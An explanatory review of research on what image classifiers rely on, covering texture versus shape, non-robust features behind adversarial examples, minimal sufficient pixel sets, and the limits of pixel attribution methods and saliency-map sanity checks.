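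*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on artificial data in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied only on the simplest feature, so they failed when it no longer predicted the label. Photographs seldom contain a simple feature that always predicts the label, which may be why ResNet50 also learned to detect whiskers and insect legs. The preference for simple features is not always harmful. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) finds that networks tend to perform best when the strength of this preference suits the task.

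## Which visual patterns classifiers come to rely on

A classifier can lower its training loss by using any pattern that helps predict the label, even one that people wouldn't use or can't see. For example, a zebra's stripes may predict the label as well as its outline does. Networks also tend to learn simple patterns first, and these may not be the ones a person would name. Researchers find out which patterns a classifier uses by changing images in controlled ways and measuring how its predictions change.

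### Texture and shape

Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested whether CNNs depend more on texture or on shape. They used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane's outline with the texture of clocks. People tended to classify these cue-conflict images by shape, while CNNs trained on ImageNet tended to classify them by texture. The idea that CNNs are biased towards texture became widely accepted.

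Another result from the same year seemed to support this. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNets, CNNs in which even the last layer has small receptive fields. A BagNet adds up evidence from small patches, so it can't use how distant parts of an object are arranged. It still reached high accuracy on ImageNet.

This shows that small patches are enough for many photographs, but an ordinary CNN might still use the arrangement of parts. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) tested this in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, using CNNs whose largest receptive fields were 11 to 227 pixels wide. They froze each trained network and added a second one that combined the first network's features across the whole image. In one version, they first shuffled the features' positions in the same way for every image. Shuffling features instead of pixels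 avoids creating false edges.

On ImageNet, the second network improved accuracy slightly when the features were in their proper places, but not when they were shuffled. On a dataset of hand-drawn sketches, which have no texture, the improvement was large for networks with small receptive fields, and shuffling reduced it. CNNs can therefore learn how parts are arranged, and this matters more when images have no texture.

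ImageNet classes also differ in how much their scores change when features are shuffled. Farahat and colleagues shuffled the features at test time only and compared each class's score before and after. In the network with the smallest receptive fields, some classes kept 91% of their score and others only 5%. Zebras, brain coral and rapeseed fields were among the least affected, and water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts among the most. But even for sketches, receptive fields wider than 47 pixels in the first network helped little more. A field that size covers about 4% of the image, so most of the useful features seem to be parts rather than whole outlines.

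### Removing one cue at a time

The cue-conflict test measures which cue a network prefers when two cues conflict. A network could prefer texture in such images and still classify ordinary photographs well without it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues make this objection in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), and also criticise the test's design. The "texture" included colours and pieces of outline, and it filled the background as well as the object, so the images contained more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

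Their own test removes one cue at a time. They chose 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and showed them to 20 people for 200 milliseconds each. To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted local shape. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and five of the twelve networks kept:

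| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, not texture. But the comparison between the columns is not quite fair. By their own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a sample of ImageNet photographs, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape, so we would expect the shuffle to hurt performance more. Shuffling also adds false edges between the pieces. The results show that a CNN can do without much of the fine texture in a photograph, which is evidence against a strong texture bias,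 but they don't establish how much more it relies on shape.

Comparisons within a column are more reliable, because every network received the same images. The two versions of ResNet50 have the same architecture, yet one kept 28% of its accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle and the other 62%. The difference must come from training, although modern training may include image alterations that happen to resemble the test. The training data also affect which features a network relies on. ResNet50 depended more on colour when Burgert and colleagues trained it on medical images, and more on texture when they trained it on aerial and satellite images.

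CLIP ViT, a transformer trained to match images with captions, came closest to people. Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions direct training towards the meaning of an image rather than its low-level details. None of the networks had more than 88 million parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger vision models now in use.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Classifiers may also rely on patterns that, unlike texture and shape, people can't see. An adversarial example is an image altered very slightly, usually by following the gradient of the network's loss, so that a classifier gets it wrong. People often can't see the alteration. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such alterations work because they change patterns that predict the label in ordinary photographs.

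In their definition, a feature is any function *f* that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose there are two classes, with labels *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. Leaving out the exact thresholds, the definitions are

```
useful:           average of  y · f(x)  > 0
robustly useful:  average of  min over δ of  y · f(x + δ)  > 0
```

Here δ is any change below a chosen size. For example, a feature for fur might have an average of 0.8 that the worst small change lowers only to 0.5, which makes the feature robust. A faint pattern of differences between pixels might have an average of 0.6, but a small change could lower it to −0.4, so that it points to the wrong class. This pattern is a useful but non-robust feature. Ordinary training favors features by how useful they are, regardless of whether they are robust.

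To test whether non-robust features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong. They chose a new class for each photograph, such as "frog" for a photograph of a dog, and altered the pixels slightly until a trained ResNet50 assigned the image to that class. They stored the image with the new label, although a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs.

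| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the visible features can only lower the network's accuracy. For example, if every dog in the training set is labelled "frog", a network that learns to recognise visible dogs will call them frogs in the test. The network still did much better than the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10, so it must have learned from the small alterations.

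This account also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often works on others, since separately trained networks may learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the most affected by adversarial examples made for the original ResNet50.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also concludes that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, an explanation of its decisions can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

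### Objections and later tests

Gabriel Goh objected that the alterations might also add traces of visible features. He found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy when the classes were chosen at random. The objection doesn't apply to the version with fixed classes, where relying on visible features leads to wrong answers.

Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that worked on one network but not on others trained in the same way. A network trained on these examples learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeats this experiment on CIFAR-10, along with the one that uses ordinary adversarial examples. Training on ordinary adversarial examples gave 62.0% accuracy with random classes and 33.4% with fixed ones. Training on examples that worked on only one network gave 11.3%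 and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit patterns in the data, while others exploit faults of a single network, which Crawford and colleagues call bugs.

To estimate how common each kind is, they trained four more networks in the same way as the one under attack, but from different random weights. If an alteration hardly changes their average output, it is probably a bug. If it changes that output about as much as replacing the image with one from the other class, it has probably changed a feature that the networks share.

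When each brightness value could change by at most 3 steps out of 255, about 40% of the successful adversarial examples for an ordinary ResNet50 were close to pure bugs, meaning that they changed the output of the other networks by less than a tenth of the normal difference between classes. The share fell to 14.5% with a limit of 5 steps and 0.2% with a limit of 8. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes also undid most bugs. After these changes, the network returned to the correct label for 86% of the examples designed to fool it alone, while ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time.

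The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that searches for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It reduced the share of near-pure bugs at 3 steps from 40% to 16%, but left the size of the alteration needed to change the shared features at about 3 steps on average. Adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training set, raised that size to about 13 steps. Five networks of the same design could share a fault that isn't in the data, so the results of training new networks on the altered images are better evidence than this measure that non-robust features are real.

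In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues asked whether these features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. Following the method of Ilyas and colleagues, they made one set of images containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on both sets in four ways, three of which used no labels, then tested whether a linear probe could predict the class from each network's activations.

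On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the robust images reached at least 79% of the accuracy of networks trained in the same way on the original photographs. Non-robust images worked well for training with labels, but the figure was 43% with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, and 31% in the worst case. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts that depend on the type of training. Their result limits the uses of these features but doesn't contradict the original finding, which was only that they predict labels. The non-robust images also came from a network trained with labels, so they may suit that kind of training best.

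*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests a different explanation, that networks may be vulnerable because their layers store more features than they have units. The directions of these features overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the target, but activating all 50 by 0.1 adds 0.5. Ordinary images rarely activate so many overlapping features together, but an adversary can alter an image so that it does.

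Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, they could test only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real network. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, as we would expect if those versions had less superposition. But reconstruction error is an indirect measure, and the experiment doesn't show that superposition makes ResNet18 vulnerable.

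This account is compatible with a new network learning from the training set whose labels look wrong. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an adversarial alteration activates a mixture of features that are useful in themselves, which gives the new network something to learn. If so, what looks like a single invisible feature may be many ordinary features, each weakly activated.

### Small sets of pixels that are enough

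Adversarial examples add something to an image. Researchers have also done the reverse and removed as much of an image as possible without changing the answer. In 2021, Carter, Jain and colleagues, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, started with a CIFAR-10 image and repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least. They stopped when 5% of the pixels were left, or about 51 out of 1,024. The remaining pixels kept their original colours but looked meaningless. Four people who tried to classify 100 such images were right 19% of the time, compared with roughly 94% for people looking at whole images. The results for ResNet18 were very different:

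| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images | Whole images | 95.2% |
| Whole images | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Whole images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier treats parts of an image that mean nothing to people as strong evidence for a class. They found it in ImageNet models such as Inception v3, a CNN that needed only about 9% of an image's pixels, on average, to reach 90% confidence. Those pixels were often near the border. In a pizza image, they mostly showed the edge of the plate and the table. In a giant panda image, they included bamboo, and in a traffic light image, they were in the sky.

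Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain valid statistical patterns of the dataset, because new networks could learn from them and classify new images reduced in the same way. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the original network had access to the whole image when the pixels were selected, even for test images. The positions of the remaining pixels may therefore reveal which class the original network predicted, and a new network could learn to infer the class from those positions. Carter and colleagues based the selection on the network's prediction rather than the true label, but this doesn't remove the problem, since the prediction was usually right.

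Another of their results fits this concern. A second ResNet18, trained on whole images from different random weights, was right on only 26% of the test images reduced to the pixels selected for the first one. We would expect a much higher figure if those pixels contained patterns that every classifier learns from CIFAR-10. The random pixels give cleaner evidence because no network helped to choose them. A network trained on them was still right 51% of the time, so even scattered pixels contain a good deal of information about the class.

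The most demanding test of whether a pattern is a statistic of the dataset or a fault of the model is whether networks trained on it can classify unaltered photographs. Non-robust features pass this test, so they are real statistics of the dataset, although a person might not want a classifier to use them. Adversarial bugs fail it and are faults of a particular network. Small pixel sets fall somewhere between. Sky does appear with traffic lights in photographs, and bamboo with pandas, but the set of pixels that is enough for one network to classify an image is often not enough for another.

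Carter and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging the outputs of several networks and by using input dropout, which removes a random fifth of the pixels from each image. Each method increased the number of pixels needed. Input dropout lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary test images from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on images with noise, blur and other distortions.

### Pixel sets across architectures

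*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compares 15 ImageNet models from five architectures by their minimal sufficient pixel sets, the smallest sets of pixels that are enough for a model to give its original class. A program masks different combinations of regions and checks whether the model still gives that class. It divides the important regions into smaller ones and repeats the process from many starting grids. It then ranks the pixels by importance and adds them to a blank image until the original class is the top answer again. The resulting set is only approximately the smallest, and other sufficient sets may exist.

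On average, Inception V3 needed 24% of the image, and the three versions of ResNet152 needed 13% to 14%. The vision transformers called ViT needed 10% to 16%, and the recent ConvNeXt CNNs needed 5% to 8%. EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion parameters, needed 5.4%.

The sets also differed in position. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. The coefficient is 1 for identical sets, and it ranged from 0.14 to 0.30 between the best models of different architectures. The overlap is low partly because the sets differ in size. If one set covers 5.4% of the image and another 23%, the coefficient can't exceed 0.38, even when the first lies entirely inside the second.

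Kelly and colleagues suggest that the very small sets may be a sign of overfitting. But the EVA and ConvNeXt models were among the most accurate in the comparison, with about 89% of answers correct, compared with 80% to 84% for the Inception models. Another possible explanation comes from Farahat and colleagues, who found that CNNs with larger receptive fields could classify smaller crops of an image, apparently because they had learned more reliable features for parts of objects. Or the newer models may simply handle masked images better, which look unlike ordinary photographs.

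Carter and colleagues found that sufficient pixel sets were smaller for misclassified images, while Kelly and colleagues found that they were slightly larger, by 2.6% of the image. Carter and colleagues counted a set as sufficient if the classifier reached a fixed level of confidence, whereas Kelly and colleagues required only that the class be the top answer. The size of a pixel set is therefore not a dependable sign of a mistake.

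### How architectures combine parts of an image

Two networks may use the same parts of a bird but combine them differently. Suppose one has a confidence of 0.9 when given the beak, wing and tail, and 0.7 when any one is missing. The other has a confidence of 0.9 when given just the beak and wing, or just the tail and feet, but only 0.2 if neither pair is complete. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, call the first behaviour compositional and the second disjunctive. Either behaviour can help a network recognise a partly hidden object.

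One study tested whether classifiers behave compositionally or disjunctively by dividing each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and blurring all but a few of them. A program searched for minimal sets of patches that gave at least 90% of the classifier's confidence for the whole image. It then removed patches from these sets one at a time and counted the smaller sets, called sub-explanations, that still gave at least half of the original confidence. Many sub-explanations indicate compositional behaviour, while many small minimal sets with few sub-explanations indicate disjunctive behaviour.

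| Model | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T, a transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S, a transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, trained to imitate a CNN | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

The transformers were more compositional than the older CNNs, but ConvNeXt-T, a newer CNN, had more sub-explanations than DeiT-S, a transformer. Training a transformer to imitate a CNN also made it behave much like the CNN. The choice between attention and convolution therefore can't fully explain the differences between these models.

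Jiang and colleagues changed other parts of the design to find the cause. Smaller filters reduced ConvNeXt's sub-explanations by about 40%. Normalisation, the step that rescales activations inside the network, had a larger effect. ConvNeXt and Swin use layer normalisation, which rescales the channels of an image together. Older CNNs use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately across a batch of images. Switching from layer to batch normalisation reduced the number of sub-explanations from 3,090 to 673 in the small-filter ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in a similar version of Swin. The number stayed high with group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels together.

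This may be because batch normalisation lets a few channels with very large activations dominate the result. Jiang and colleagues found such channels in the ConvNeXt trained with batch normalisation. The model's confidence drops sharply if the patch that activates one of them is missing.

Larger sets have more subsets (64 for a set of six patches, 256 for a set of eight), so part of Swin's high count may come from the size of its sets. Set size is less likely to explain the change in ConvNeXt, where the average was about 6.5 patches with either kind of normalisation. Kelly and colleagues also object that the threshold is relative to the original confidence. If that confidence was low, a set of patches can count as sufficient even though the network's top answer is a different class.

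Jiang and colleagues also tested whether different models use the same regions of an image. They scored how much each part of an image contributed to one model's answer (a pixel attribution map), then showed the highest-scoring regions to another model. All types of model could classify images well from regions chosen for older CNNs, but older CNNs did much less well with regions chosen for ConvNeXt. The older networks seem to use a smaller range of features, most of which the newer ones use too. The newer types also differed enough to complement one another. Averaging the predictions of a ConvNeXt (82.1% accuracy), a Swin transformer (81.2%) and a ResNet50 (80.0%) gave an accuracy of 82.9%.

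## In what sense features are not reducible to pixels

Features do reduce to pixels in the sense that anyone with an image and a trained classifier's weights can compute every activation in the network exactly.

People who say that a feature is more than its pixels may mean that its activation is generally not a sum of separate contributions from the pixels, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Or they may mean that a description in terms of features can explain things that a description in terms of pixels does not. Many different pixel patterns can produce the same feature, and listing the brightness values in one pattern does not show what the patterns have in common.

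Neither claim implies the other. The average brightness of an image is a sum over its pixels, but many images share the same average. Conversely, if a unit responded to exactly one image, its activation wouldn't be a sum over pixels, because the unit would activate only when every pixel had the right value at once.

The claim about sums also has exceptions inside a classifier. Before the ReLU, the output of a first-layer filter is a weighted sum, so each pixel value contributes separately. After the ReLU, the contributions are no longer separate, because a pixel value affects the output only if the whole weighted sum is above zero.

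### A two-pixel example

Consider an image of two pixels, each black (0) or white (1), and a contrast detector that outputs 1 when the pixels differ and 0 when they match. Two ReLUs are enough to build it:

```
f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)
```

This detector is a small version of the 3 × 3 edge filter combined with its mirror image. Suppose all four possible images are equally common. The detector then outputs 1 half the time, whether the left pixel is white or black. Neither pixel alone helps predict the output, although the two together determine it.

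A pixel attribution is a score for each input variable saying how much it contributed to one output. A common way to compute such scores is the Shapley value. It comes from game theory, where it divides the earnings of a team among its members. Here the pixels are the members and the output is the earnings:

```
φᵢ = Σ_S  [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
```

The number of pixels is *n*, and *S* runs over all sets of pixels that don't include pixel *i*. The value *v*(*S*) is the average output when the pixels in *S* keep their actual brightness and the others vary at random. In effect, we reveal the pixels one at a time, note how much the average output changes when we reveal pixel *i*, and average this change over all possible orders.

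In the image (1, 0), the left pixel is white and the right one is black. Before we reveal either pixel, the average output is 1/2. Revealing the left pixel leaves it at 1/2, and then revealing the right pixel raises it to 1. If we reveal the right pixel first, it changes nothing, and the left pixel then adds 1/2. Each pixel's Shapley value is therefore the average of 0 and 1/2, or 1/4.

Now compare the detector with a function that really is a sum of separate contributions:

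```
g(x₁, x₂) = 1/2 + x₁/2 − x₂/2
```

For the image (1, 0), this function also outputs 1. Revealing either pixel raises its average output by 1/4 in either order, so both Shapley values are again 1/4. The two functions have the same output and the same attributions for this image, but they behave differently on others:

| Image | Contrast detector | Additive function |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
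| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1/2 |

If we flip both pixels, the detector stays at 1 and the additive function falls from 1 to 0. Someone who knew only the output and the two attributions couldn't predict which would happen.

No other additive function matches the detector either. In any additive function, the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to the same total as the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both totals are 1 for *g*, but they are 2 and 0 for the detector. The additive function with the smallest average squared error is the constant 1/2, which does not depend on the image.

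The detector's attribution for each pixel also depends on the other pixel. A white left pixel has a Shapley value of 1/4 in the image (1, 0) but −1/4 in (1, 1), where the output is below average. Under the additive function, its value is 1/4 in both images.

### Interactions between pixels in trained classifiers

The gap between the two totals is an interaction, an effect of both pixels together that isn't the sum of their separate effects. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured such interactions in vision transformers trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For two pixels A and B, their measure is in effect

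```
‖ f(image) − f(without A) − f(without B) + f(without both) ‖ / ‖ f(image) ‖
```

Here *f* gives the class scores, and "without" means that the average colour replaces the pixel. The result is zero if the effect of removing both A and B equals the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

In 100 images from each dataset, pixels interacted less the farther apart they were. Pixels on the boundary of an object interacted less with their neighbours than pixels in its interior did. When Singhvi and colleagues mapped each pixel's average interaction with its neighbours, the outline of the original picture was visible. Boundary pixels interacted more with the object than with the background at short distances, but there was little difference at long distances.

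Singhvi and colleagues suggest that changing one pixel beside an edge hardly alters how the region looks, whereas changing one in a uniform area might. Another possible reason is that units like the two-pixel detector would also produce low values at edges. For the image (1, 0), with mid-grey as the replacement, the formula gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. The detector isn't additive, but it acts like a plain difference when the left pixel is brighter, and greying the pixels never reverses that order. A low value therefore doesn't show that two pixels contribute separately, although a high value does show that they interact.

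The measure also covers only pairs of pixels, while a unit that detects dog heads depends on thousands of pixels at once. Whether a score is a sum can also depend on the size of the pieces being added. A BagNet's class score is a sum over image patches, but the evidence from each patch isn't a sum over its pixels.

### What a pixel attribution is relative to

To compute a Shapley value, we have to decide what replaces each hidden pixel. In the two-pixel example, the hidden pixels varied at random. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes between letting the hidden pixels vary freely and letting them vary only in ways that fit the visible ones. The two definitions agree if the pixels are independent, as in the example. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so the definitions can give different scores for the same image.

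We could also replace every hidden pixel with black. For the image (1, 0), the white pixel then gets a score of 1 and the black pixel 0, because only the white pixel differs from the reference. If we use white instead, the scores are 0 and 1. The same detector and the same image therefore have three sets of scores:

| Reference | Left pixel (white) | Right pixel (black) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all four images | 1/4 | 1/4 |
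| Black image | 1 | 0 |
| White image | 0 | 1 |

Each of these compares the image with something different, and none is a mistake. Sarpong and Commey therefore conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that researchers should report the ones they make.

Exact Shapley values are also impractical for large images, since the number of possible orders is astronomical even for 100 × 100 pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a cheaper method called Integrated Gradients. It moves in a straight line from a reference image *x*′ (the baseline) to the actual image *x* and adds up the gradient along the way:

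```
IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ  dα
```

The baseline is often a black image, and the images along the line then gradually brighten. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate the integral.

Integrated Gradients follows the line because the gradient at the image can miss an input that matters. For example, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*) rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2, its gradient is 0, although changing *x* to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over the line from 0 to 2, which gives 1/2, and multiplies it by the distance of 2. The attribution is therefore 1, the full change in output.

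With a black baseline, the factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel, so the formula also gives these pixels zero attribution, no matter how much the output depends on their being black. In the contrast detector, the white pixel gets all the attribution.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is 0 for both, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, because only that input limits the result. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs change from the baseline to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

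### An impossibility theorem

The two-pixel example might be an oddity. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the same problem affects a large family of methods and models. Their theorem applies to every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
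- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of one input variable each, every variable gets the attribution that it would get from its own function alone.

Both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have these properties.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a classifier's output stays flat or rises as one pixel gets slightly brighter or darker, and has to decide from the attributions alone. Specificity is the probability of answering "flat" when the output is flat. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "rising" when it rises. Bilodeau and colleagues take both probabilities for the model on which the decision rule does worst. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "rising" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on the attributions can guarantee more:

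```
specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity
```

The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as rising and falling.

A model with a single input shows why. Suppose that the pixel has a brightness of 0.5, the baseline is black, and we want to know what happens between 0.4 and 0.6. Here are the outputs of three possible models:

| Brightness | 0 (baseline) | 0.4 | 0.5 (actual) | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
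| Flat model | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rising model | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Falling model | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Completeness requires an attribution of 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 in all three cases, so we can't tell them apart by their attributions. We can also change the attribution without changing the behaviour near 0.5. If the flat model output 0.3 for a black pixel instead of 0, the attribution would be 0, and if it output 1.3, the attribution would be −1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model exists for any combination of local behaviour and attribution.

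The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range the question is about, as a black image usually does. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any given way near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Linear models don't, and their attributions do reveal how the output will change.

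The guarantee concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show whether attributions mislead for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues give some evidence that they do. They prove that for a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, with certain baselines, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

They also ran experiments on CNNs trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and chose 20 test images. They then changed individual pixels by up to 10% of their range to test whether brightening a pixel raised the output more than darkening it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Estimated Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing at predicting either result.

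On the image datasets, the plain gradient and two other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the image also predicted poorly. The theorem can't explain this, because the gradient isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it gives the right answer for small enough changes. A 10% change may be too large for it. The image experiments therefore show that pixel scores are poor predictors in these networks, but not that completeness and linearity are the only reason.

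The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to ask the model directly, by changing the input and running the model again. Suppose that the output can change at most *L* times as fast as the pixel. To find out whether changing the pixel by up to δ can change the output by ε or more, we try *n* random changes. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

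```
1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ
```

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough for a probability of 92%. Bilodeau and colleagues put the number of trials at roughly 20,000 for ten pixels together, such as those of a watermark, and it grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Nobody could test all combinations of AlexNet's 150,528 input variables this way. But many practical questions involve only a few features. A researcher who suspects that a classifier relies on the background can replace the background in some photographs and compare the classifier's answers.

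### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Researchers usually display pixel attributions as a saliency map, a picture in which pixels with high scores are bright. These maps often look convincing because they show the object's outline. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an ordinary edge detector produces similar pictures without using the classifier or its training data.

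"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on the network at all. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

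The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, which makes the maps look cleaner. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers of the network had random weights.

The shape of a bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients map even after several blocks of the network had been randomised, but the signs of the scores changed, which the map's brightness does not show. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, the ranking of the pixels was similar before and after randomisation, but when they included them, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports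 a correlation near zero after randomising only the last layer.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later questioned what failing the tests means, arguing in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so the correct map for a trained network may look much like the map for a random one. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, the network received two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and had to classify the one that belonged to a certain group of classes. Guided backpropagation passed the test on this task because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for the untrained one.

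Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, a method that produces pure noise would get an excellent score, because two noise pictures have nothing in common. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, so a faithful map should show it as unimportant both before and after randomisation. In a test that blurred the highest-scoring regions, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output better than the plain gradient did, although it does worse under randomisation.

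The tests remain useful for ruling methods out. If a map really doesn't change when the network does, it can't explain that network. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses weight randomisation this way, as one diagnostic among several. A map that passes does depend on the network, but its scores may still be wrong.

### Where, but not what

Even a reliable saliency map doesn't show which property of the highlighted pixels the classifier is using. If the map highlights a bird's beak, the classifier may be using the beak's colour, shape or texture, or a faint pattern that people can't see. The small sets of pixels that are enough for a network to reach its answer raise the same problem, since they often look meaningless to people. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) describes this as the difference between where a model detects something and what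 it detects there.

Their own experiment concerns the "what". For each ImageNet class, they collected images that ResNet50 assigned to that class and broke down the activations of its last convolutional layer into six directions. For each direction, they searched photographs that the network assigned to *other* classes for the best-matching piece. They stacked the six pieces into one image. For "basketball", the pieces came from photographs that the network had classified as a balloon, a racket, a wooden spoon, a rugby ball and, in two cases, a volleyball. The network classified the combined image as a basketball. The procedure worked for 710 of the 1,000 classes.

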